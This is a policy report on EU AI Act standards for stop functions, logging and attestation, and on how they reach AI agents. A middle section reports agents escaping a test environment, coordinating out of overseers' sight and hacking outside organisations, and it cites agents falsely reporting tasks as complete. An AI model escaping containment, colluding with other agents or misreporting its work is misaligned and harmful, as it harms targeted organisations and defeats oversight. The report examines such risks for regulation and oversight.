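The Commission's demand for "objectively verifiable criteria" favours measurable results. According to iTeh Standards, an earlier technical report from JTC 21 covers the challenges of assessing software engineering, data quality and engineering processes. These subjects mostly concern how a company develops a system, but an assessor must test a stop function on the finished product.

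A standard can combine the two approaches by fixing the method for calculating a threshold and the test for checking it, while letting its value vary. A water company and a robot manufacturer would then have different time limits, but an assessor could check both the same way.

### A model clause for a stop function

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any draft standard. The figures in brackets are for the water network, where a pipe bursts 20 seconds after a fault begins and the sensor takes 3 seconds to detect the fault.

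| Part | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | After a stop command from a person or an automatic trigger, the system shall give up control and the equipment shall reach the documented safe state. |
| Threshold | The transition shall take no more than half the time between detection of a fault and the earliest expected harm (half of 17 seconds, or 8.5 seconds). The failure rate shall be below 1%, with 95% confidence. |
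| Test method | The assessor shall trigger the stop 300 times on the version intended for release, under conditions drawn at random from the documented range of use. These shall include overload, a lost network connection and a controller that does not respond. A trial fails if the transition is late, the equipment leaves its safe limits, or the AI system resumes control without a command. One failure means that the system fails the test. |
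| Evidence to keep | The software version and its hash, the conditions of each trial, the times of the command and the safe state, and the results of every test, including abandoned and failed ones. |

The network's four-second transition would pass easily. The assessor would still have to judge whether 20 seconds is a realistic estimate of the time to a burst, because a provider that claimed 60 seconds would get a much easier limit. The clause also tests only the equipment, so it would have to accompany a test of whether operators notice faults.

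Keeping the failed results prevents a provider from cheating by repeating a test until it passes and presenting only that result. A stop function that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing a 300-trial test. If the provider repeated the whole test 14 times without fixing anything, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once.

### How many trials are enough?

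Suppose a stop function fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it works in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

Zero failures in 300 trials would therefore be unlikely if the failure rate were 1% or higher. In statistical terms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

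| Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time with no failures, at 2 minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 1 hour |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | 1,000 hours |

Each tenfold improvement in the bound requires ten times as many trials. The provider must also decide before the test whether to allow one failure, since extending a test after a failure changes the probability of passing.

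A good stop function can fail such a strict test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A provider that wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a stop function that fails much less often than the threshold allows.

The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the function is used. If operators stop the water controller twice a year, a 1% failure rate means one failed stop in 50 years on average. If an automatic stop triggers every week, the same rate means about one failed stop every two years.

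### When trials are not independent

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Pressing the same button 300 times while little else is happening meets neither condition. Software given the same input in the same state will usually do the same thing, so those 300 trials might provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose the stop works unless two alarms arrive in the same second, which happens in 2% of real emergencies. An assessor who never tested simultaneous alarms would see no failures in 300 trials and would wrongly report a failure rate of at most 1%. If the assessor drew the conditions for those 300 trials at random from real emergencies, the chance of missing the fault would be 0.2%. But nobody has a complete list of future emergencies to draw from.

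Earlier trials can also affect later ones. A controller might run short of memory after 50 stops, or learn from the first 100 trials that a certain pressure pattern comes before a stop. Restoring the original state between laboratory trials prevents this, but then the test does not show how the controller behaves after months of learning.

Frequent updates are a more practical problem. If the provider released a new version every week and repeated 3,000 trials each time, testing on one rig would take 100 of the week's 168 hours. Ten rigs would cut this to 10 hours. A cheaper option would be to separate the stop function from the AI system, as with the independent pressure switch. Model updates would then leave the stop function unchanged, and most of the old results would still be useful.

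### What counts as a substantial modification?

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after every update. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. The requirement applies even if only the current deployer continues to use the system.

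The Act does not require a new assessment when a system changes through continued learning that the provider planned for. Such learning could therefore make a test result obsolete, unless the provider has limited what the system can learn and checks that it stays within those limits.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition to a retailer's recruitment software. If the retailer starts using the software to judge existing staff for promotion, adds their attendance records and has it analyse videos, the change is probably substantial. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

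| Change to the recruitment software | Why it is hard to classify |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all jobs instead of entry-level jobs | The software is the same, but it affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | The data are of the same kind, but accuracy may shift between groups |
| The retailer lowers the cut-off score in the settings | The code is the same, but the risk may change |
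| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | The answer depends on whether the original assessment covered such a change |

Changes to safety thresholds, filters and human oversight can also affect compliance. Raising the pressure at which the water controller stops automatically might take a few seconds in a settings menu, but it could matter more than retraining the model.

A planned update to one system can also affect another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. Recalibrating the first could make the second perform worse, even though nobody had changed the second and neither system had undergone a substantial modification. An assessor who tested each system separately would miss this effect.

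Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria, a typology of changes and lists of examples. Quantitative thresholds could make the rules more predictable, but Schnurr thinks they should not favour particular technologies. The paper comes from the think tank CERRE. Its members, who include Apple and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series. Companies that update their products often would benefit from a generous definition, though clear examples would help assessors too. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026.

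Until there is guidance, providers have a reason to describe planned changes broadly in the first assessment, so that later updates count as foreseen. An assessor could reasonably accept a broad plan if it included a test for each kind of change. For example, the provider might promise to repeat the 300 stop trials after any update that changed the pump controls.

Schnurr points out that under the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. To avoid retesting the stop function, the provider would have to show that the modification did not affect it, which is much easier if the function is independent of the model.

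If a deployer makes the substantial modification, it becomes the new provider and has to arrange the assessment. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and, where relevant, technical access for testing.

### Testing logs and attestation

A log is easier to test because the assessor can create events and check whether the log records them. For the recruitment tool, the assessor could submit 100 invented applications, some with missing pages or in unsupported languages, and have a recruiter decide on each. With six events per application, the log should contain 600 records with the right content. The assessor could then fill the storage to see whether the tool responds as its documentation describes, and delete a record to see whether anyone can detect the deletion.

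Large samples are easy to get, because the tool writes 12,000 records on a normal day. The assessor could compare them with the employer's own count of applications to see whether any were missing. If none were, the rule of three would put the loss rate below 0.025%. But that rule assumes records are lost independently, and one crash could wipe out a thousand in a row, so the assessor should also cause some crashes.

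These tests show only whether the tool records the events on its list. To judge whether the list is right, the assessor could plant a fault, such as the misreading of two-column CVs, and ask someone who does not know about it to find the cause from the log alone.

Attestation needs fewer trials because a correct verifier gives the same answer every time. A few well-chosen tests are more informative than 3,000 identical ones. The assessor would change one character in the hospital's model file and check that the verifier rejects it, then replay yesterday's evidence and check that the verifier rejects that too. The assessor should also install an approved update and check that the verifier accepts it, because the hospital would soon be tempted to switch off a verifier that rejected legitimate versions.

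Repeated trials cannot show how well the hardware resists attack. A failure rate from trials is a reliable guide only if conditions vary by chance, whereas an attacker looks for a condition that defeats the hardware and then uses it every time. The assessor would have to rely on a security evaluation of the chip or hire specialists to attack it. Even if the specialists failed, a more skilled attacker might succeed.

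## Do these standards reach AI agents and general-purpose models?

The draft standards apply to an AI agent only if it has a high-risk use, and they do not apply to general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models can follow a code of practice instead, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by using software tools to carry out a series of actions it chooses, such as searching a catalogue, sending an email and placing an order. Most agents run on a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

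### Separate rules for models and systems

The recruitment tool is a system, and the high-risk requirements apply to it because it ranks job applicants. If its provider built it on another company's language model, Chapter V of the AI Act requires that company to document the model, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Chapter V adds duties for models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations or if the Commission designates it (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). The developer must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from intruders.

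The Act allows for harmonised standards on these duties too. A cited standard that covered them would give a presumption of conformity with Chapter V, and the Commission must request such standards "as applicable", a phrase that sets no deadline (European Union, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The 2025 request and the standards now in preparation concern high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which mentions no plan for standards on general-purpose models.

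### What the code of practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The chapter covers models "and not AI systems", but developers must consider the systems they can foresee others building on their models.

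After releasing a model, a developer must gather information about the model's capabilities and effects. A developer that sells its own agent must also monitor the model inside that agent. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, privacy-preserving logs and monitoring of the model's hidden reasoning, but lets the developer choose. Independent evaluators must get free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, unless the developer can show that the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

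The rules on serious incidents are more precise:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

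The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, the developer must submit a final report that analyses the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm. A developer that kept no records could not write this analysis, so the reporting duty indirectly requires logging. The developer must keep its incident documentation for at least five years, ten times the AI Act's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems.

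For security, a developer must decide which attackers to defend against and choose suitable protection. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the measures include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. They mainly protect the model from people who might steal or misuse it.

An agent that attacks other organisations from inside the developer's own network is a different problem. The code's list of possible safety measures includes defences against a model that undermines its other safeguards, and tools for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identifiers, but these are examples and a developer may choose others. None of the code's ten commitments specifies a stop function. A developer must restrict or withdraw a model whose risks become unacceptable, but that decision affects the whole product,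 and a customer with one misbehaving agent needs a faster way to stop it.

### The July 2026 incident and the Commission's questions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Test environments can therefore fail to contain agents, and a monitor that examines each agent separately may miss what hundreds are doing together.

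Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office has been able to enforce Chapter V since 2 August. It first used these powers that month, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October it sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

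Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised the Commission's questions in late November:

- How many incidents happened?
- Where was the EU affected?
- How have the companies changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices?
- Are new frontier models becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest?

The last question matters most for runtime controls. If an agent's written reasoning stops revealing its plans, even a complete log of that reasoning will be much less useful, and monitors will have to rely on the agent's actions.

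In early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January, and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The legal basis is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The code of practice covers development before a model's release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

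The incidents also strengthened calls for outside checks. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

### When is an agent high-risk?

The AI Act does not mention agents as a category. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent is an AI system like any other and that its use determines which rules apply. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, even if both run on the same software. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) also finds that agents are not necessarily high-risk.

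This is awkward for companies that sell agents for any purpose their customers choose. Nannini and colleagues see two options. A company can exclude sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit, both in its contracts and in the software, or it can design the agent to meet the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger. The first option is cheaper, but it works only if the software refuses those uses.

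### Why agents strain the drafts

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act tacitly assumes that AI systems have clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and clearly divided responsibilities. Agents can violate all three assumptions.

An agent can create sub-agents and delegate work to them. If one agent creates five sub-agents and each of those creates five more, 31 agents work on a task that a person gave to one. According to Nannini and colleagues, the international draft on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is written for a bounded system that presents separate outputs to a human reviewer. They also found that the ISO standard on impact assessment has no method for identifying everyone sub-agents might affect.

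Agents can also act faster than people can check their actions. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to review each, reviewing them takes about 33 hours, a full day's work for more than four people. Reviewing the actions afterwards would avoid the bottleneck, but Nannini and colleagues warn that this may not be enough by itself for irreversible actions, such as a payment or a change to a live database.

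Instructions are a poor way to limit an agent. A model told not to delete files may still delete them because it misunderstood, an attacker hid new instructions in a document it read, or its training rewarded evading oversight. Nannini and colleagues therefore argue that providers must enforce limits outside the model. If an agent only needs to summarise email, its connection to the mailbox should let it read messages but not send or delete them.

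An agent that remembers past tasks may change its behaviour without any update. Remote attestation of the model file would still show a match, because the change is in the agent's memory. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and permissions at regular intervals and comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the market without some way to trace such changes. Their paper predates the July 2026 postponement, so for the Annex III uses this conclusion now applies from December 2027.

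### Example: an agent that buys pumps

Suppose the water company buys a purchasing agent from a software firm. The company tells the agent to order two replacement pumps at €4,000 each, and limits each order to €10,000. The agent uses three other companies' services: a supplier's ordering system, a payment service and a carrier's booking system.

The supplier accepts the order, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent assumes the order failed and tries again every five seconds. By the time a confirmation arrives, it has placed ten orders in less than a minute. The water company has bought 20 pumps for €80,000 instead of two for €8,000, although no single order exceeded the limit.

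#### Who holds the logs?

Each organisation has part of the record:

| Organisation | What its records show | What they do not show |
|---|---|---|
| Water company | The instruction and the limit | The repeated attempts, if the agent runs in the software firm's cloud |
| Software firm | Ten attempts to order | That the supplier accepted the first nine |
| Supplier | Ten valid orders | That the customer wanted only one |
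| Payment service | Ten payments of €8,000 | What the customer had asked for |
| Carrier | Ten deliveries to one address | Whether this is unusual |

If the agent were high-risk, the software firm and the water company would have to keep the logs they control. The other three companies are neither providers nor deployers of the agent, so the AI Act's logging duties would not apply to them. The draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, could improve the software firm's records, but it could not make the supplier share its own.

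A shared reference number would solve much of the problem. The software would create one number for each intended purchase and attach it to every attempt, so the supplier could reject the second order as a duplicate. After a failure, an investigator could use the number to match the five sets of records.

Software outside the model should write the log, because an agent's own account of its purchases would be weak evidence. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise.

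#### Who can stop it?

Several companies can stop part of the process. The software firm can shut the agent down, the payment service can block transfers, and the supplier can refuse orders. The company that runs the underlying model could cut off access, but this might also stop work for the software firm's other customers.

The water company's best option is to revoke the agent's permission to place orders, because this works even if the agent ignores a command to stop. Any sub-agents need to lose their permissions too, including those the company doesn't know about. If every permission expires after a minute unless the software renews it, a forgotten sub-agent will soon be unable to buy anything.

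None of these stops reverses an order that the supplier has already accepted.

#### What is a safe state after an order?

The answer depends on how far the purchase has gone:

| Stage | A reasonable safe state |
|---|---|
| No order yet | The agent discards its plan |
| Ordered but not paid | The first order stands, and the supplier cancels the nine duplicates |
| Paid but not shipped | The agent makes no more payments, and a person requests refunds |
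| Shipped | A person decides which pumps to keep and which to return |

A safe state for an agent has to include its unfinished transactions with other companies, and someone has to be responsible for settling them. Freezing the agent isn't enough, because the carrier will deliver all 20 pumps unless someone intervenes. Cancelling everything would be simpler, but the water company might then have no spare pump when one breaks.

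Prevention is easier. A limit of €10,000 a day, instead of per order, would have let through only the first purchase. The company could also hold every order for ten minutes before sending it. Ten identical orders are easy to notice, and a ten-minute delay hardly matters for pumps that take days to arrive. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval, so the agent could keep ordering office paper while the pump orders wait.

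#### Would the Act require any of this?

Articles 12 and 14 would probably not apply, even though the buyer runs critical infrastructure, because buying pumps is not a listed high-risk use.

The agent might become high-risk if the water company also let it choose freelance engineers to install the pumps, because Annex III covers recruitment and access to self-employment. If the software firm had excluded this use, the water company would become the provider under Article 25 because it had changed the agent's purpose. It would then be responsible for logging and stop functions in software it did not write.

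### Who is working on standards for agents?

European work on agents is at an early stage. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for its advice.

The drafts do consider agents, however. Nannini and colleagues report that the January 2026 working draft of the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, used an email agent as an example and identified open-ended code execution as a risk. The risk management draft takes a system's autonomy into account. ETSI, by contrast, excluded browsers with AI agents from EN 304 617, its browser standard for the Cyber Resilience Act.

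ISO and IEC are amending their standard on AI terminology and expect to address definitions of agents. Their guidance on AI cybersecurity, ISO/IEC 27090, reached its final draft in March 2026. It covers hidden instructions and the misuse of permissions through chains of tools, but has no testable requirements.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme for agents in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) supports industry-led standards and open protocols that let agents work together, and includes research on security and identity. The identity research is the most relevant to the purchasing agent, because a supplier needs to know which agent is placing an order and on whose behalf. NIST's guidelines will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects such standards to influence procurement and financial supervision.

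### Does Europe need new standards for agents?

Nannini and colleagues cite The Future Society's conclusion that the European standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". A standard written for a single provider's system does not easily cover a task that passes through five companies, or a plan that hundreds of agents share. Companies also disclose little voluntarily. In a 2025 index of 30 agent products, which Nannini and colleagues also cite, fewer than 10% of developers reported external safety evaluations.

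On the other hand, the AI Act's requirements do not depend on a system's design. A provider of a high-risk agent must already manage its risks, log its actions, let people intervene and protect it from attack. A separate category for agents could encourage companies to call their products something else. Harmonised standards take so long to develop that the category might also be out of date by the time it was published. There are also few validated methods for evaluating groups of agents, so the drafters would have little established practice to write down.

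The second case is stronger for controls within one company. If the purchasing agent were high-risk, an assessor could use the existing requirements to ask for a daily spending limit, a delay before orders and a log written outside the model. But different companies still need a common way to identify an agent, match their records and pass on a command to stop. A short technical standard for these tasks would be more useful than a second set of rules on risk management and oversight.

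Such a standard could start outside Europe. If the Commission's proposed reform opens the system to more outside specifications, these could include protocols that emerge from NIST's programme. But the standard would be voluntary for an ordinary purchasing agent, which is not high-risk, unless a customer required it by contract or legislators widened the law.

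## Can one set of runtime controls serve every sector?

Factories, carmakers, trading firms and hospitals could share definitions and a log format for runtime controls, but not a safe state or a time limit. Cutting the power stops a metal press safely, but it could kill a patient on a ventilator.

Each of these sectors already has its own rules on stopping or recording. They show how much a common standard could cover.

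### Machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires most machines to have an emergency stop. The device must stop the dangerous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". The stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine. If several machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

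Two standards add detail. EN 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts the power to the moving parts at once.
- Category 1 uses the power to brake the machine, then cuts it.
- Category 2 brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

EN ISO 13850 allows only stop categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. The manufacturer chooses between them in its risk assessment, and the standard does not set a single stopping time for all machines.

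The regulation also requires a machine to log interventions and each new version of its safety software, and these records must remain available for five years after the upload. A machine whose behaviour can change through learning must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. Both logs serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an injured worker has no right to them under this law.

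A machine must also be able to identify its installed safety software at any time. This resembles remote attestation, but the regulation does not require the machine to sign its response, so a tampered machine could return a false one.

### Why a ventilator is different

A factory press can have a brake that springs shut when the power fails. The danger comes from the press's own energy, so stopping it makes it safe, and the factory loses one unfinished part. But a patient on a ventilator depends on the machine's energy and could suffer brain damage within minutes of losing it. The ventilator's safe state is therefore one that keeps the patient breathing, with the help of a battery, a simpler operating mode or a nurse with a hand-operated bag.

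The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a device to have a power-failure alarm if the patient's safety depends on an external power supply. IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for devices that automatically adjust treatment based on measurements of the patient, provides for a fallback mode when the automatic control fails. EN 62304, the main standard for medical device software, covers how a manufacturer develops and maintains the software but sets no stopping time.

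The difference also arises within sectors. A crane that lifts scrap steel with an electromagnet drops its load when the power goes off. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires that a power failure cause no hazardous situation and that the machine not drop anything it is holding. A rule requiring all machine builders to cut the power would be wrong.

### Cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane at up to 130 km/h. It applies on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The European Union planned to make the regulation compulsory by adding it to a list of binding UN vehicle rules.

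When the system cannot continue, it prompts the driver to take over, and it must make the warning more urgent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", braking to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre must not begin sooner than ten seconds after the first prompt, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once.

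A car travelling at a constant 130 km/h would cover about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, would take another nine seconds and 163 metres. The car would therefore stop 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the first request.

The car also needs a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, to show whether the driver or the driving system was in control. It records events such as activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and severe failures. Each entry has a reason where appropriate and a time accurate to one second, and the software version must be identifiable. The driving system cannot be switched on unless the recorder works, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the driving system must issue a takeover request. The AI logging drafts could usefully include the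 same rule for systems that can hand over safely.

### Algorithmic trading

Investment firms that use trading algorithms must have a "kill functionality" under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589. In an emergency, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all connected trading venues. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Elsewhere, the regulation requires real-time monitoring to produce alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

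The kill function does not reverse completed trades. If a faulty algorithm has already bought a million shares, the firm still owns them and can lose money on them. Stopping the purchasing agent that ordered 20 pumps would likewise not have cancelled the orders the supplier had accepted.

### The rules compared

The table covers only the sectors' own rules and leaves out the AI Act. The last column concerns a ventilator that adjusts itself automatically.

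| | Machinery | Automated lane keeping | Algorithmic trading | Ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | A person, an open guard or a protective device | No response from the driver, or a severe failure | A decision by the firm in an emergency | A fault or a clinician, who switches to a fallback instead of stopping |
| Time allowed | As quickly as possible without new risks | At least 10 seconds' warning, except after a severe failure | Immediately | No common figure |
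| Safe state | Dangerous movement has stopped and cannot restart by itself | Standstill with hazard lights on | No unexecuted orders | The patient keeps breathing |
| What is recorded | Interventions, software versions and, for learning machines, safety decisions | Changes of control, manoeuvres, collisions and failures | Every order, for high-frequency traders | No general list |
| How long it is kept | Five years, or one year for safety decisions | Until newer entries overwrite it | Five years | No general period for device logs |
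| Who may read it | National authorities, on reasoned request | Depends on national and regional law | Financial supervisors, on request | No general rule |

A machine must stop as fast as it safely can, but the car must normally wait at least ten seconds to give the driver a chance to take over. A common maximum stopping time would therefore not serve the main purpose of the car rule.

The logs are more alike, but they differ in scale and in how accurate their clocks must be. The UN experts who prepared the car rules were considering a capacity of 2,500 entries, which they expected to last six months at about 14 entries a day. The recruitment tool that writes 12,000 records a day would fill the same memory in five hours. The car's clock is allowed to be wrong by a second, while EU rules have required high-frequency traders' clocks to be accurate to 100 microseconds, which is 10,000 times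 stricter.

### Which law applies to which system?

The AI Act applies in different ways to these systems:

| System | Place in the AI Act | Where its rules on runtime controls come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI-controlled ventilator | Annex I, Section A | The AI Act and medical device law together |
| Robot arm with an AI safety component | Annex I, Section B | The Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add AI requirements |
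| Car with automated lane keeping | Annex I, Section B | Vehicle law |
| Credit-scoring software | Annex III | The AI Act, with some duties handled under financial law |
| Trading algorithm | Not listed as high-risk | Financial law |

A trading firm's kill function is therefore a useful precedent for the AI Act's standards, although those standards would not apply to the firm.

#### The power to limit the AI Act

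The European Union's 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act for products in Section A, which also includes toys and lifts. The Commission may do so only where the law covering the product protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well, and only if overall protection does not fall. It must specify by 2 August 2027 which systems and duties are affected.

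A ventilator manufacturer could argue that medical rules on alarms and fallback modes protect patients at least as well as the stop function in Article 14. The same argument would be weaker for the logging requirement in Article 12, because medical device law has no general duty to log events during use.

The Commission may find little duplication to remove, since Recital 37 of the amendment describes the AI Act's requirements as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. The Commission's power to grant exemptions also does not extend to Article 26. If it exempted a device from logging, the hospital would still have a duty to keep logs under its control, but the device might not produce any.

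Manufacturers may have little time to adapt. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such an act and can extend the period by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the requirements apply to products.

#### The change for machinery

The legislators moved machinery to Section B because they wanted a "sectoral approach" that would avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

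The duties of deployers in Article 26 are not on that list. A factory using a robot arm that is high-risk only as machinery would have no duty under the AI Act to keep the logs or to suspend use when the robot seemed dangerous. Workplace safety law would have to cover those duties.

The Commission will also have to reconcile two purposes for the same log. The machinery log exists only to show authorities that the machinery conforms, whereas logs under Article 12 of the AI Act are also meant to help the deployer monitor the system. If the Commission reflects Article 12 in full, the factory should get useful access to its robot's log.

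The sectoral approach depends on horizontal standards for now, because machinery manufacturers can rely on those cited under the AI Act until machinery has standards of its own. JTC 21's logging standard might therefore be the first to apply to robot arms.

### One horizontal standard

JTC 21's drafts on logging and human oversight cover every sector. This suits uses such as ranking job applicants or assessing benefit claims, where software developers have no equivalent of the emergency-stop standards that machine builders have had for decades. A company that sells in several sectors would also have fewer documents to follow.

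The comparison table shows that the four sectors share neither a time limit nor a safe state, so a horizontal standard has to let each provider choose its own. The European Commission partly accepts this in its 2025 request. It acknowledges that standards cannot always consider every intended purpose, and asks for standards that offer at least a range of technical solutions that a manufacturer can assess for its own system.

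The weakness is that the company sets the limit it has to meet. A robot manufacturer could decide that two seconds is an acceptable stopping time, and an assessor would find it hard to object without a figure from the sector.

### Separate sector standards

The legislators' decision on machinery is the clearest recent support for leaving the rules to each sector. Sector committees know their own hazards, and their standards can be precise because they cover fewer situations. A committee on ventilators, for example, would not need to explain why a machine should keep running after a fault.

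Most sectors had no established AI standard of their own, though some had started work on them. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists a British standard for validating AI in healthcare, BS 30440, and an ISO specification for safety-critical AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. An aviation standard, ARP6983, was in preparation.

The main objection to separate standards for each sector is that a recruitment company could wait years for a committee to form. Separate standards would also work badly for products that span sectors. A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital is a machine working among patients, and it might need to stop for a person in a corridor while keeping a refrigerated compartment running. A supplier that sold one vision system to both carmakers and robot makers could have to produce two log formats for the same event.

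### A common core with sector thresholds

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes combining horizontal standards with "profiles" for individual sectors. The horizontal standards would define the methods, processes and structure of the evidence, and the profiles would add thresholds, operating conditions and acceptance criteria. For example, a clinical profile could require a minimum disease detection rate in tests of how a model handles unfamiliar data, while a rail profile could use the same tests with different limits.

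Bisconti and Galisai want a standard to specify log fields such as inputs, outputs, the model version, the data sources used and any actions taken through other software. Safety-relevant logs should also have synchronised clocks and a way to detect tampering.

Applied to stopping, a common record might look like this. The values are illustrative.

| Field | Robot arm | Car | Trading algorithm | Ventilator |
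|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | 7.2 | 5.0.3 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| Cause | Guard opened | Driver did not respond | Losses passed the firm's limit | Sensor failed |
| Source of the command | Guard switch | Driving system | Risk manager | Built-in monitor |
| State reached | Arm still, power off | Standstill, hazard lights on | No unexecuted orders | Fixed breathing pattern, alarm on |
| Time from command to that state | 0.4 seconds | 9 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

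One program could read all four records, and an investigator could see what happened without learning four formats. The definitions matter as much as the format. In the last row, the car took nine seconds to stop from the start of the manoeuvre, but 19 from the first request to the driver. Unless the standard defines when timing starts, two carmakers could report different times for identical stops.

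The record does not show whether 0.4 seconds was fast enough for the robot arm, because that depends on a threshold the sector would have to supply.

Machinery standards already use a common method to set limits that vary by machine. EN ISO 13855 helps manufacturers decide how far from a dangerous part to place a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when a hand interrupts them. At short distances, the calculation uses a hand speed of 2 metres per second. If a press takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the hand can travel 40 centimetres, so the curtain must be at least that far away, plus an allowance for how far fingers can reach before a beam detects them. A press that takes longer to stop needs a greater distance, but manufacturers calculate it the same way.

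A shared standard can specify more about logging than about stopping a system. Logs of the time, software version, event and cause are useful in every sector. On stopping, a shared standard could do little more than define terms, require the safe state to be documented and set out a method for testing it. That would still help an assessor moving from robots to ventilators know which questions to ask.

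The proposal also has weaknesses. Bisconti and Galisai warn that sectoral and digital authorities could each assume the other is responsible for a control, and they recommend cross-training and cooperation to prevent this. Profiles on logging and stopping for ten sectors could also add 20 documents, and JTC 21 is already late with its existing work. Until a sector had its profile, providers would have to set their own thresholds, as they would under a purely horizontal standard.

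#### Does the Commission's request allow it?

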